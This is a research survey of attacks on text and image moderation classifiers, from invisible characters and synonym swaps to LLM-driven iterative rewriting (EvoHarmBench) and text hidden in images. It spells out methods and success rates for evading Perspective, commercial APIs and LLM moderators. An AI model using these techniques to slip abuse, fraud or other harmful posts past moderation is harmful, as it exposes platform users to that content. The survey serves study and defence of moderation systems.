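They chose where to make these changes with an evolutionary search, which starts with 32 random sets of changes, combines them over up to ten rounds, and keeps the versions that disturb the output most. The search uses only the classifier's output. The researchers applied it to eight models for tasks ranging from translation to toxicity detection, including Perspective and an IBM classifier. Every model was vulnerable to at least three of the four kinds of change, and three insertions were enough to make most of the models useless.

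This attack preserves meaning by design, because readers cannot understand two strings differently when both produce the same image. Whether the images match depends on the font. Boucher and colleagues used one widely available font to decide which characters were invisible and took their look-alikes from lists that the Unicode Consortium publishes, but another font may draw a visible box or a slightly different letter. With deletion controls, an attacker usually has to send the raw string straight to the classifier, because most programs discard the erased characters when someone copies the text.

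Kahu and Ahuja, the students who removed the spaces from tweets, also tried encoding tricks. They tested every attack on both Perspective and HateSonar, an open-source logistic regression classifier, using the deletion method to find the worst words in each tweet. The table gives the share of all tweets that each classifier no longer labeled toxic.

| Alteration | Perspective | HateSonar |
|---|---|---|
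| Swapped letters in the worst words | 31.2% | 20.9% |
| Invisible spaces in the worst word | 46.9% | 40.6% |
| Look-alike letters in three words | 57.2% | 47.7% |
| Underscores in place of spaces | 78.5% | 67.2% |
| Spaces removed | 79.8% | 48.3% |
| Underscores and look-alike letters | 79.8% | 68.2% |

Changing the boundaries between words was more effective than disguising the worst words against both classifiers. The abstract gives a higher figure for the last attack, 86.8%, because it includes tweets that Perspective did not score because it identified their language as unsupported. Those tweets would evade moderation if a platform published posts that received no score, but not if it held them for review.

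The results probably understate HateSonar's weakness. HateSonar's word rankings did not match the students' judgement of which words were toxic, so the students attacked the words that Perspective had ranked highest. The classmates who saw examples all thought the examples were still hateful.

### Synonyms that change the meaning

Spell-checkers can undo a typo, and software can strip out invisible characters. Neither helps if every word in the text is an ordinary one. TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, replaces important words with synonyms. BERT is a language model from Google that researchers often train further to classify text. The attack has four steps:

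1. Rank the words by the change in the classifier's output when each one is deleted, and skip function words such as "the".
2. For the top word, collect up to 50 candidates whose embeddings lie close to it, using embeddings built specially to group synonyms.
3. Discard candidates that are a different part of speech, or that move the embedding of the whole sentence too far.
4. If any remaining candidate flips the label, use the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original. Otherwise use the one that lowers the score most and go on to the next word.

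The special embeddings are necessary because ordinary ones group words that appear in similar contexts, including opposites. Li and colleagues noticed that "better" could be the nearest neighbour of "worst".

On short film reviews, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5% by changing about one word in six. When it chose the words to replace at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. Removing the check on sentence similarity brought accuracy down to 6.2%, so some of the most effective substitutions were also those that changed the sentence most.

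Jin and colleagues asked two native speakers to judge 100 altered reviews. The judges' labels for the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time. The altered reviews averaged 0.91 for similarity to the originals, on a scale where 1 is "similar", 0.5 is "ambiguous" and 0 is "dissimilar". The team also published some of its failures, including sentences where "shows" became "testify" and "kid" became "girl".

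Later work was more sceptical. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) recommends asking people whether a change preserved the meaning, rather than how similar the two sentences are, because sentences that differ by one word may seem similar even if that word reverses the meaning. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021), crowd workers rated individual word changes from four attacks. TextFooler did best, but only 22% and 24% of its changes scored above "Somewhat Agree" in two sets of ratings. Even at 24%, a text with three independent changes would have about a 1% chance of all three scoring that high.

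These low ratings are compatible with the 92% agreement on labels, because a reader can recognise a clumsy synonym as wrong and still see that the review is negative. But a swap can also change the label people give. *Double Perturbation* (2021) describes an attack that first looks for a natural variant of a sentence on which a synonym swap will fool the classifier, and then makes the swap. Annotators gave the same sentiment before and after the swap for 71% of these vulnerable sentences, compared with 85% for the same swap in the original sentences. Some of the disagreement therefore comes from annotators' ordinary inconsistency or from the swap itself, but people's labels also changed more often on the sentences that fooled the classifier.

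This problem is especially serious for toxicity, which Jin and colleagues did not test, because a synonym for an insult is often milder. If the score drops when "foolish" becomes "silly", the classifier may be right, whereas a drop when "foolish" becomes "fo0lish" is an error because the insult has not changed. A test of synonym attacks on abusive comments would need readers to judge whether the new version is as abusive as the old one.

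### Harm outside the words

Some comments are harmful only because of what came before them. For example, "I completely agree" is friendly as a reply to a recipe but hateful as a reply to a call for violence. A classifier that receives only the reply cannot distinguish the two, so the hateful one can get through without any changes to its text.

In *Toxicity Detection: Does Context Really Matter?*, Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020) measured how often context changes whether a comment in a Wikipedia discussion seems toxic. They had people label comments with and without the discussion's title and the previous comment. Context could make a comment seem more or less toxic, but in one of their experiments it reversed the label of only about 5% of comments. They found no evidence that giving classifiers the same context improved performance. Comments whose label depends on context may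 be too rare in ordinary data for a classifier to learn from. Their rarity is little reassurance if people write them deliberately, and the previous comment is only a small part of the context that a regular participant would know.

Implicit hate, a related problem, demeans a group without any slur or insult. The main test collection is ToxiGen, which Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) describe in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* as about 250,000 English statements on 13 minority groups, all generated by the language model GPT-3. They tested Llama Guard 2, Meta's language-model moderator, on a sample in which half the statements were toxic. It classified 69.2% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. BERT and its variant RoBERTa classified 82.4% and 86.0% correctly after training on ToxiGen itself, but they may have learned patterns in GPT-3's writing that would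 not help with posts written by people.

These errors are ordinary misses rather than evasion, because nobody altered the statements. An attacker could still exploit them by turning an insult that the classifier would catch into an insinuation, which it often misses.

### Switching off an attention head

Furniturewala and Zubiaga then looked for the parts of a classifier that an attack exploits. BERT, RoBERTa and Llama Guard 2 are transformers, networks whose layers contain attention heads. Each head passes information between tokens, so the representation of one word can reflect the others. The versions of BERT and RoBERTa used here have 144 heads each, and Llama Guard 2 has 1,024.

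The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa separately on ToxiGen and on human-written comments released by Jigsaw, then attacked all four classifiers with a white-box method that uses gradients to choose replacement tokens. One classifier correctly labelled "Your observations are consistent with those of most imbeciles" as toxic, but did not flag it when "terms" replaced "observations", even though the insult was unchanged. The attack succeeded on between 32.6% and 69.1% of the texts, depending on the classifier. The researchers do not report asking readers whether the altered texts kept their meaning.

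Next, they took the texts on which the attack had succeeded, so accuracy started close to zero, and set the output of one head at a time to zero. Switching off a single head raised accuracy on the altered Jigsaw comments by as much as 70.4 percentage points for RoBERTa and 50.5 for BERT. When the researchers identified the heads using half of the altered texts and tested them on the other half, the results differed by less than one point. On ToxiGen, switching off the best single head recovered only about 24 points for either model, which suggests that classifiers of implicit hate divide the computation among more heads.

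The 70.4 points seem to promise a cheap repair for evasion, but most of the gain comes from harmless comments. Only 583 of the 7,400 Jigsaw comments under attack were toxic. The attack on RoBERTa succeeded 2,415 times, so in at least three-quarters of the successes it had made the classifier flag a harmless comment. Another experiment in the paper separates the two kinds of error. The researchers switched off two heads in RoBERTa and varied the share of toxic comments in the test set:

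| Toxic share of the test set | Points of accuracy recovered on altered comments | Points of accuracy lost on unaltered comments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87.1 | 1.7 |
| 30% | 67.6 | 10.9 |
| 50% | 48.6 | 19.5 |
| 70% | 29.6 | 27.9 |
| 90% | 9.9 | 36.9 |

Accuracy on a mixed set is a weighted average. With *t* for the toxic share,

recovery = t × (recovery on toxic comments) + (1 − t) × (recovery on harmless comments)

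The five results lie almost exactly on a straight line. Extending the line to both ends gives a recovery of about 97 points for harmless comments and about zero for toxic ones. Switching off the two heads therefore stopped the false positives but helped the classifier catch almost none of the toxic comments that had evaded it. Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret these heads as detectors of toxic content, and a classifier without its detectors will rarely flag anything.

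This also explains why the repair seemed to do so little harm. About 8% of comments in the ordinary Jigsaw data are toxic, so a classifier that flagged nothing would be about 92% accurate. Switching off the two heads lowered RoBERTa's accuracy only from 94.5% to 93.9%.

The ToxiGen results are more encouraging. With two heads again switched off, the same calculation gives a recovery of about 14 points for BERT and 40 for RoBERTa on toxic statements.

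For Llama Guard 2 on ToxiGen, switching off one head raised accuracy on successfully attacked statements from 3.3% to 40.6%. Furniturewala and Zubiaga did not measure the effect on unaltered text, so the change could similarly have lowered accuracy there. The most vulnerable heads were mainly in the first two of the model's 32 layers, whereas the heads that mattered most for unaltered statements were in the middle. No head ranked in the top ten for both. This separation gives some hope that a repair could leave normal moderation intact.

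The attack succeeded on 1,609 of 2,000 statements, or 80%. But Llama Guard 2, with an accuracy of 69.2%, would have classified only about 1,380 of the 2,000 correctly before they were altered, so the success rate probably includes statements it had already misclassified.

Attacks designed for the smaller models were less effective against Llama Guard 2. Of the ToxiGen statements that had fooled BERT, 15% turned a correct answer from Llama Guard 2 into a wrong one, as did 8% of those that had fooled RoBERTa. Among the toxic statements alone, the figures were 42% and 31%.

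## Tests of commercial text-moderation services

Hosted moderation services return only scores, so researchers can't switch off parts of them to see what changes, as they can with BERT or Llama Guard 2. Instead, they audit a service by sending it labelled examples and counting its mistakes. Two large audits used ordinary sentences to measure how much hate a service misses when nobody is trying to evade it, which is the baseline for judging any attack.

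### Audits without an attacker

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) is a set of 3,728 short sentences for testing hate-speech classifiers, grouped into 29 tests that each measure one ability. For example, "I hate immigrants" belongs to a test of plain hostility, and "I love immigrants" to a test of harmless sentences that name the same groups. The team drew on earlier research and on interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. Five annotators labelled each sentence, and the team removed any on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label.

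In December 2020, Perspective classified 89.5% of the hateful sentences correctly but only 48.2% of the harmless ones. It did worst on harmless sentences that resemble hateful ones, correctly classifying 15.6% of those that quote hate to condemn it and 3.8% of those that negate a hateful statement, such as "No Muslim deserves to die". Hosseini and colleagues had found the same problem with negation in 2017.

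Five of the tests misspell hateful sentences, using swapped letters, missing letters, joined words, spaced-out letters, or digits in place of letters. Perspective detected 76% of these sentences, compared with 95% of the correctly spelt hateful ones. The misspellings therefore reduced detection by about a fifth, even though the researchers had not chosen them to fool Perspective.

SiftNinja, a service from the company Two Hat, missed 87% of the misspelt sentences, but it also missed 93% of the correctly spelt ones, so the misspellings do not explain its poor result. Röttger and colleagues caution that passing a test shows only that a classifier lacks one particular weakness.

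*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger audit, which sent five million queries to five services between March and August 2024. It used four datasets of hateful and harmless texts. Civil Comments, published by Jigsaw, contains long comments, and HateXplain contains short, explicit posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and the machine-written ToxiGen focus on implicit hate. Each cell below gives the share of hateful texts that the service missed, then the share of harmless texts that it flagged.

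| Service | ToxiGen | SBIC | Civil Comments | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 51.9% / 7.2% | 25.1% / 12.9% | 8.1% / 7.5% | 20.0% / 44.2% |
| Google Natural Language | 35.5% / 39.1% | 22.4% / 50.3% | 1.8% / 58.4% | 4.0% / 76.8% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 33.2% / 5.6% | 53.4% / 9.0% | 25.6% / 17.1% | 8.9% / 41.1% |
| Microsoft Content Moderator | 63.9% / 16.4% | 42.0% / 32.0% | 28.1% / 20.4% | 10.3% / 61.2% |
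| Perspective | 75.4% / 1.2% | 55.0% / 21.8% | 20.9% / 3.3% | 20.6% / 42.3% |

The reported figure of 33.2% for the share of hateful ToxiGen texts that OpenAI's service missed is doubtful. Half of the ToxiGen texts were hateful, so the service's reported accuracy of 70.3% and false positive rate of 5.6% imply that it missed about 54% of the hateful ones. The same calculation matches the published results for the other four services.

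Every service missed more hate in the two implicit datasets than in the two explicit ones. Part of the problem was the threshold. Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful ToxiGen statements, yet it scored a randomly chosen hateful statement above a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time. Many hateful statements scored above most harmless ones but below the threshold, so a platform could have caught more of them by lowering it. Google's service, by contrast, missed only 1.8% of the hateful texts in Civil Comments because it flagged most texts, including 58.4% of the harmless ones.

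Results also depended on which group a text was about. Google's service flagged 385 of the 400 ToxiGen statements about Jewish people, although half were harmless, and its false positive rate reached 99% for some groups. Most services often missed hate against disabled people, and Microsoft's was especially prone to missing hate against Asian and Latino people.

For each group, Hartmann and colleagues report how often a service ranks a hateful text above a harmless one, using a mixture of texts about the group and texts from the whole dataset. Random guessing would score 50%. On ToxiGen, OpenAI's endpoint scored between 82% for women and 93% for disabled people, and Perspective scored between 72% for Latino people and 90% for women. Microsoft's service scored 49% for LGBTQIA+ people. These figures measure how well a service separates hateful from harmless text, not how much hateful text it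 misses at a given threshold. Hartmann and colleagues do not publish a full set of miss rates by group.

To find out why the services made these mistakes, the team swapped the names of groups in otherwise identical sentences. Averaged over the services, "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42 for toxicity and "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36. The team also used SHAP, which masks words in many combinations to estimate how much each contributes to a score. Names of groups pushed harmless texts over the threshold, while positive words such as "lucky", "health" and "brave" helped keep hateful texts under it. Gröndahl and colleagues had used "love" to similar effect.

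Two of the researchers then classified the causes of 1,086 misses. Implicit hate accounted for 19% to 28% of each service's misses, and unusual spelling for no more than 3%. The spelling figure partly reflects how rare such spellings are in the datasets, because nobody had respelt flagged texts until they passed. It therefore doesn't show that the services could read misspellings, and an attacker can cause these misses deliberately by respelling words.

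Services also disagree with one another about identical text. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) ran more than 1.3 million generated sentences through seven systems and found marked differences, especially for some demographic groups. Some of these differences reflect policy. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation endpoint treated a slur as harmful even in a compliment, while other systems gave more weight to the overall sentiment. A comment that one platform blocks may therefore pass unaltered on another.

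### Harmful words inside harmless reviews

Yang and colleagues added an attacker by spreading the words of a harmful message, up to ten words long, through a glowing review of a hotel, film or product and making them stand out visually. A reader notices the emphasised words and joins them into a message, but a classifier receives a longer text that is mostly praise.

The researchers began with 108 layouts, which varied the position of the harmful words, how they were split, and how they were emphasised. They narrowed these to ten in two rounds of tests with human readers. In the first, 120 people compared pairs of layouts containing the same message and chose the one in which it was easier to recognise. In the second, 250 people read texts in the best 21 layouts on smartphones, reported whether they saw anything harmful, and typed out what they had seen.

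Some participants who reported recognising the whole message had typed only a word or two of it, and others had copied words from the survey question. After the researchers corrected for this, recognition ranged from 72% to 92%, and ten layouts reached the required 80%.

This is stronger evidence of readability than most attack studies offer, but the survey warned participants about harmful language and asked them to find it. In separate surveys with only harmless texts, participants reported harm about 3% of the time, so they were not simply answering "yes" every time. Someone scrolling through hotel reviews without a warning might notice less of the harmful language.

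The researchers tested thirteen moderation systems and published detailed one-attempt results for ten. The table below shows the results for the most recognisable layout, which 92% of participants could read. The overall rates are averages of the published results for hate, violence, sexual content, self-harm and insults, weighted by category size.

| System | Unaltered messages flagged | Messages flagged inside reviews | Range across the five categories |
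|---|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety | 76.8% | 13.0% | 11.6–16.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Google) | 96.5% | 9.3% | 6.8–11.8% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 94.3% | 3.0% | 2.3–4.4% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 89.0% | 2.3% | 0–4.5% |
| Perspective | 72.0% | 1.8% | 0.9–5.9% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 88.3% | 1.8% | 0–2.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | 87.8% | 0.5% | 0–1.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B (Meta) | 85.5% | 0% | 0% |
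| Enkrypt AI | 75.0% | 0% | 0% |
| ShieldGemma 9B (Google) | 54.3% | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4o flagged 94.3% of unaltered messages and Perspective flagged 72.0%, but each caught only a few of the messages inside reviews. Azure did best, with 87% of texts passing, though its lead is uncertain. In another experiment in the same paper, which used the same layout and messages of various lengths, about 99% of texts passed Azure. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that results vary between their evaluations but don't explain this gap.

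They also tried different thresholds for Azure and Perspective. No threshold gave much protection without making the service much worse at distinguishing ordinary harmful texts from harmless ones.

### What the older attacks add

For comparison, Yang and colleagues ran three older attacks on the same kinds of messages: DeepWordBug, TextBugger and a version of TextFooler that uses look-alike letters. About 32% of the altered messages passed Perspective, 19% passed OpenAI's endpoint and 9% passed GPT-4o. They call this moderate success, but the rates include messages that a service would have missed even without the changes.

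On average over the three attacks, about 6% of the messages that Perspective originally flagged escaped detection after alteration. This figure comes from rearranging the formula that links the two evasion rates to get (R − m) / (1 − m), where *m* is the share of messages missed before alteration and *R* is the share that passes afterwards. For Perspective, *m* is 0.28 and the average *R* is 0.326, which gives 0.046 / 0.72.

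| System | Passed before alteration | Passed after alteration (average of three attacks) | Estimated share of flagged messages that escaped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 28.0% | 32.6% | 6% |
| OpenAI moderation endpoint | 11.8% | 18.9% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.8% | 8.9% | 3% |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 23.3% | 33.2% | 13% |
| Amazon Comprehend | 11.0% | 17.4% | 7% |

Perspective looks much weaker than OpenAI's endpoint if every message counts, but slightly stronger if only messages flagged before they were disguised count. Most of the 32% of messages that evaded Perspective would have passed without any disguise. The evasion rates for individual attacks on Perspective support this interpretation, since they were almost identical, between 32.4% and 32.8%.

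These estimates are rough because the tests of unaltered text and of the older attacks used different sets of messages. The published percentages imply about 400 messages in the first test and 249 in the second. For ShieldGemma 9B, the calculation gives a negative number, because 45.8% of messages passed before alteration and about 38% afterwards. An error of several percentage points could change the order of the services in the last column.

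The low figures suggest that Perspective had become harder to evade with misspellings. In 2018, Li and colleagues' TextBugger attack succeeded 60.1% of the time on comments that Perspective almost always classified correctly before alteration. Jigsaw's later move to a byte-level model may explain some of the improvement. But the messages in the newer study came from AdvBench, a collection built for attacking chatbots, and Yang and colleagues give little detail about how they ran the older attacks. A better-targeted attack on ordinary comments might succeed more often.

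The same correction barely changes the result for messages inside reviews. About 98% of all messages passed Perspective, as did an estimated 97% of those it had originally flagged.

### What the classifier receives

Yang and colleagues attribute these failures to people noticing spacing and emphasis while moderation systems work mainly on tokens. Their explanation describes text classifiers accurately but doesn't establish whether the classifiers are at fault.

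The coloured background of a highlighted word is formatting that a web page or app adds when it displays the text. If a platform sends only the words to a moderation service, the service judges something different from what readers will see. A person given the same plain text might also overlook the message. Yang and colleagues tested people on the formatted version, so their human results don't show how readable the plain version is.

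When the researchers mixed harmful words into reviews without emphasis, about 70% of the texts passed Perspective. With highlighting, 99% passed. Perspective should return the same scores for the same plain text, so either the highlighting reached it as extra characters, such as formatting tags, or the two sets of texts differed in some other way. The paper does not explain how the researchers encoded highlighting for services that accept only text.

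Taken at face value, Yang and colleagues' figures make formatting characters a likelier cause of the result than the amount of harmless text. They varied the ratio of harmless to harmful text from 0.01 to 0.9, and at least 94.6% of the highlighted texts passed Perspective at every ratio. If praise were diluting the insult, as padding did in Gröndahl and colleagues' experiments, detection should have improved as the praise shrank. At the lowest ratios, there would have been almost no praise left to dilute or interrupt the message.

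The answer affects what a platform should fix. If formatting tags lowered the scores, the platform could remove them before sending the text. If the service never received the highlighting, removing tags would not help, and the platform would need to send more information, such as a list of the emphasised words or an image of the post as readers see it. Scoring each text with and without its formatting, and asking people to read the plain version, would help to distinguish these cases.

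Some of the evidence does suggest a weakness in the classifiers themselves. Plain text preserves capital letters, and about 80% of participants recognised the message in one layout that used capitals for emphasis. A service that receives such a text gets the same letters as the reader, so lost formatting cannot explain a failure to detect the message. The 70% result for unemphasised words is also concerning, because the text that Perspective scored contained every harmful word. But it does not yet count as evasion, since nobody tested whether readers could find the message without emphasis, and some of those messages would have passed on their own.

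Yang and colleagues argue that minor adjustments will not be enough and that developers need to build knowledge of these layouts into the models. They may be right about layouts that survive in plain text, but that conclusion is premature for highlighting until someone establishes what the services received.

### Services that change or close

An audit of a live service applies only to the model running at the time. Hartmann and colleagues repeated two of their three experiments after about three months and got consistent results. But OpenAI replaced the model behind its endpoint in September 2024, the month after their audit ended, so their OpenAI figures are for an older model than the one Yang and colleagues tested. Hartmann and colleagues' Microsoft figures are for Content Moderator, a different product from Azure AI Content Safety.

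Jigsaw retrained Perspective without always announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) measured how its scores changed in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. In February 2023 they rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of about 100,000 text fragments that other researchers had scored with Perspective by September 2020. The text was unchanged, but the number of fragments scoring above 0.5 fell from 21,744 to 11,676, a drop of 46% (the paper's text gives 49%), and the average score fell from 0.29 to 0.19.

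Changes in a service's scoring over time could ruin an evasion study. Suppose a researcher takes the published 2020 scores for a set of toxic texts, misspells the texts, and scores the new versions in 2023. Many will have dropped below the threshold, and the misspellings will seem to work even if they had no effect. The only safe comparison is between original and altered texts scored at the same time.

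Perspective's scores can change enough within a few months to affect a benchmark's results. Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored outputs from the 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that used Perspective to measure toxicity and had been running for about six months. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, and one of them moved from 35th place to 23rd. The researchers recommend rescoring a fixed set of control texts whenever a new model joins the benchmark, and rescoring the older results if the control scores have changed. An evasion audit could use its unaltered texts as the controls.

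Hartmann and colleagues' *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* cites earlier research showing that Perspective scored only the opening part of a long text, a limit that its published documentation did not mention. If any of the reviews that Yang and colleagues used were long enough, Perspective would not have scored some of the harmful words. Such a miss would have nothing to do with human perception, and an auditor who relied on the documentation would have no reason to suspect it.

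Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to settle such questions by experiment. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study the service, including 83 that evaluate it. To preserve some of the evidence, they have released its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 public datasets. The release contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which researchers must obtain from the original datasets. Researchers will be able to look up how Perspective scored an archived comment, but not test how misspelling the comment would change its score. Hartmann and colleagues have asked Jigsaw to release the model's weights, which would allow such tests to continue.

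OpenAI's endpoint is still available, but Yang and colleagues tested it through a name that always points to the latest model, so a later team that gets a different result may not know whether the model changed or the original result was wrong. Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma avoid this problem because anyone can keep a copy of the weights. Both detected none of the messages inside reviews, which is one of the study's most striking results and one of the easiest to check.

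## Tests of large language and vision-language models used as moderators

Large language models can decipher misspellings and explain slang, which might make them harder to evade than classifiers trained only to score comments. But GPT-4o and two Gemini models missed most of the messages that Yang and colleagues laid out inside harmless reviews. Other researchers have tested language models with altered spellings, code words and images of text, and one team let the attacker learn from the moderator's decisions.

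A general language model detects hate in unaltered text about as well as the best specialised detectors. Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026), in *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, tested GPT-5-mini on about 7,800 machine-written texts that people had already labelled. Its F1 for hate was 0.865, compared with 0.864 for the best detector in an earlier study of the same texts. GPT-5-mini caught 92% of the hateful texts, but 18% of the texts it flagged were harmless, compared with 11% for that detector. GPT-5-mini's F1 ranged from 0.75 for texts about Asian people to 0.96 for texts about Christians.

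### Respellings and code words

Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, started with 20 false statements about COVID-19 that GPT-4o had recognised as misinformation. They altered about 10% to 50% of each statement, using seven strategies that included misspellings, emoji and code words, and asked seven language models whether the result was misinformation. GPT-4o-mini still flagged over 80% of the statements at the heaviest level of misspelling. Code words worked much better, and an average of 2.7 per statement got half the statements past the model.

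Fillies and colleagues used language models, not people, to measure whether a disguised statement was still understandable. When a statement contained a single code word, GPT-4o-mini could work out the original word in only 40% of cases. If human readers could not understand the code words either, disguising the statements this way does not count as evasion.

Chinese offers more ways to disguise a word, because a writer can replace a character with one that looks or sounds similar, or split it into its parts. In *Exploring Multimodal Challenges in Toxic Chinese Detection*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2025) applied eight such alterations to about 2,500 toxic sentences and discarded versions that native speakers found hard to read. Even leading language models failed to detect some kinds of alteration, and models from Chinese companies had no clear advantage over models from American companies.

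Both teams fixed their alterations in advance. A real user whose post disappears can change it and try again.

### Twelve rounds against the same moderator

Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *EvoHarmBench*, built a test around such retries. They collected 5,002 Chinese posts that had escaped moderation on shopping, social media and local-service platforms until users reported them. The posts cover pornography, abuse, gambling and fraud, spam, and advertisements that lure users elsewhere. The researchers sorted them into 229 clusters of 5 to 25 posts with similar meanings and disguises, then attacked each cluster for twelve rounds. Each round has four steps:

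1. A language model rewrites every post in the cluster according to a written strategy.
2. The moderator under test blocks or passes each rewrite and gives a short reason.
3. Another model compares each rewrite with the original and rates, from 1 to 5, how well a person could recover the harmful meaning.
4. A third model studies the verdicts, reasons and ratings and proposes a new strategy, which replaces the old one only if it scores higher on the same posts.

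DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp played all three of the attacker's roles. The score for a strategy on a cluster of *n* posts is

score = (1/n) × Σ (b × c), where c = (rating − 1) / 4

and *b* is 1 if the rewrite passes and 0 if the moderator blocks it. Multiplying the two numbers means that a rewrite earns nothing if the moderator catches it or if its meaning has vanished. Suppose that three of four rewrites pass, with ratings of 5, 3 and 2. They contribute 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the score is 1.75 / 4, or 0.44. For the published evasion rate, a rewrite counts as a success if it passes and has a rating of at least 3, which gives two out of four, or 50%.

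The table shows the share of posts that passed without rewriting and the evasion rates after twelve rounds.

| Moderator | Passed without rewriting | Evasion, all posts | Evasion, abuse | Evasion, pornographic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 31.7% | 73.1% | 46.8% | 78.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 36.2% | 73.2% | 57.4% | 85.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.1% | 73.0% | 48.3% | 94.3% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 39.5% | 82.8% | 62.2% | 93.2% |
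| Kimi K2.6 | 39.6% | 85.4% | 73.1% | 94.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 41.3% | 86.2% | 71.1% | 96.7% |
| GLM 5.1 | 43.3% | 88.8% | 78.6% | 98.5% |
| Average | 38.4% | 80.3% | 62.5% | 91.7% |

The abuse column has the lowest figures, and abuse is the category closest to what Perspective measures. Jian and colleagues suggest that sex and gambling allow more coded expressions.

More capable models were somewhat harder to evade. The three that missed the fewest posts at the start also had the lowest evasion rates, while three small open-weight models, each tested in two versions, had an average evasion rate of 91.2%. Training the small models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real platform lowered evasion by three percentage points for one of them and raised it slightly for the other two.

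Accuracy does not reliably predict robustness. In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) left the posts unchanged but added fake comments from a supposed human reviewer who disputed the verdict. These comments cut GPT-5.1's accuracy from 84% to 63% and Gemini 2.5's from 85% to 44%.

### How much the feedback adds

The figures for posts without rewriting come from an appendix to *EvoHarmBench*, in which the moderators judged the original posts under the same instructions. The 38.4% that passed is a baseline for these posts, but it doesn't estimate how many ordinary harmful posts a language model would miss, because these had already escaped one moderation system. The earlier formula that removes initial misses gives (80.3 − 38.4) / (100 − 38.4), so at least 68% of the posts that the moderators had caught eventually got through in readable form. The true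 share could be higher, since rewriting may have made some of the initially missed posts unreadable or easier to catch.

The change was extreme in some clusters. In one cluster of posts promoting gambling platforms, the moderators caught every original post but missed 86% of the final rewrites.

The average increase of 42 points combines the effect of rewriting a post at all with the effect of learning from the moderator's verdicts. To help separate the two, Jian and colleagues took rewrites developed against GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3.1 Pro and submitted them unchanged to the other two models. Averaged over the three models, about 35% of the original posts passed, 52% of the rewrites developed against a different model succeeded, and 75% of those developed against the model itself did. Feedback from the particular moderator therefore accounts for roughly 23 points of this 40-point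 increase. The remaining points still include some effect of feedback, because the attacker had learned from another moderator.

Success rose quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, so a block on users who fail repeatedly, which Hosseini and colleagues proposed in 2017, would have to take effect early. But a large cluster required about 300 verdicts over the twelve rounds, more than one account could easily collect. The attacker also received the moderator's reasons, whereas a user may learn only that a post did not appear.

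### The choice of attacker and judge

The 80.3% figure depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, the evasion rate was 73.0% when DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp played the attacker's roles, 39.9% with Qwen3-32B and 12.3% with GPT-5.5. In nearly four-fifths of cases, GPT-5.5 refused to help, produced a harmless rewrite or returned a warning. Gemini let through 37.1% of the original posts, so rewriting with Qwen3-32B raised the rate by less than three points and rewriting with GPT-5.5 lowered it. The model that rated readability also changed in these comparisons, so some of the difference may come from stricter ratings.

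That judge is a second weakness, because it is given the original post along with the rewrite. A person scrolling through a feed has only the rewrite, and may fail to decode a message that seems obvious to someone who knows the original. To check the ratings, human annotators examined 438 rewrites that had passed a moderator. They found that the harmful meaning survived in 84% of those the judge had rated readable and in 77% of those it had rejected. Jian and colleagues therefore treat their evasion rates as conservative. Applying the 84% to the average for the leading models would leave 67% of posts both passing and understandable, even without counting the wrongly rejected ones. But the paper does not say that the annotators read the rewrites without knowing the originals, which is the test that matters for evasion.

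The moderators were also instructed to pass a post if the evidence was insufficient. This leniency cannot explain the increase, since the instructions were the same before and after rewriting, but stricter instructions might have lowered both figures. The benchmark contains no harmless posts, so it cannot measure how many false positives stricter instructions would cause.

### Failing to read and failing to understand

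Vision-language models accept images as well as text, so a platform can use one to judge pictures that contain writing. In *Making MLLMs Blind*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested this use with SmuggleBench, a collection of 1,700 images with harmful messages. They kept an image only if at least two of three annotators could read the message.

Six of the nine techniques in the collection make text hard for a model to read. They make it tiny, cover part of it, make it faint, handwrite it, distort it, or use an image generator to build the letters into a scene, where trees and shadows, for example, form a word. The other three leave the text legible but obscure its meaning, by burying it in a page of other text, making it resemble an everyday object such as a receipt, or scattering it across the picture.

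The researchers told each model to transcribe any text and then label the image safe or unsafe. This gives the share of images labeled safe and the text-extraction rate, the share of images for which the model's response contains the harmful text. When a model labels a harmful image safe, either it failed to read the text, in which case the text is missing from its response, or it read the text but failed to treat it as harmful.

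| Techniques | GPT-5: passed / extracted | Gemini 2.5 Pro: passed / extracted | Largest Qwen3-VL: passed / extracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard to read | 98.5% / 9.9% | 84.9% / 22.6% | 90.4% / 16.8% |
| Hard to understand | 98.7% / 45.1% | 83.7% / 64.2% | 90.3% / 59.9% |
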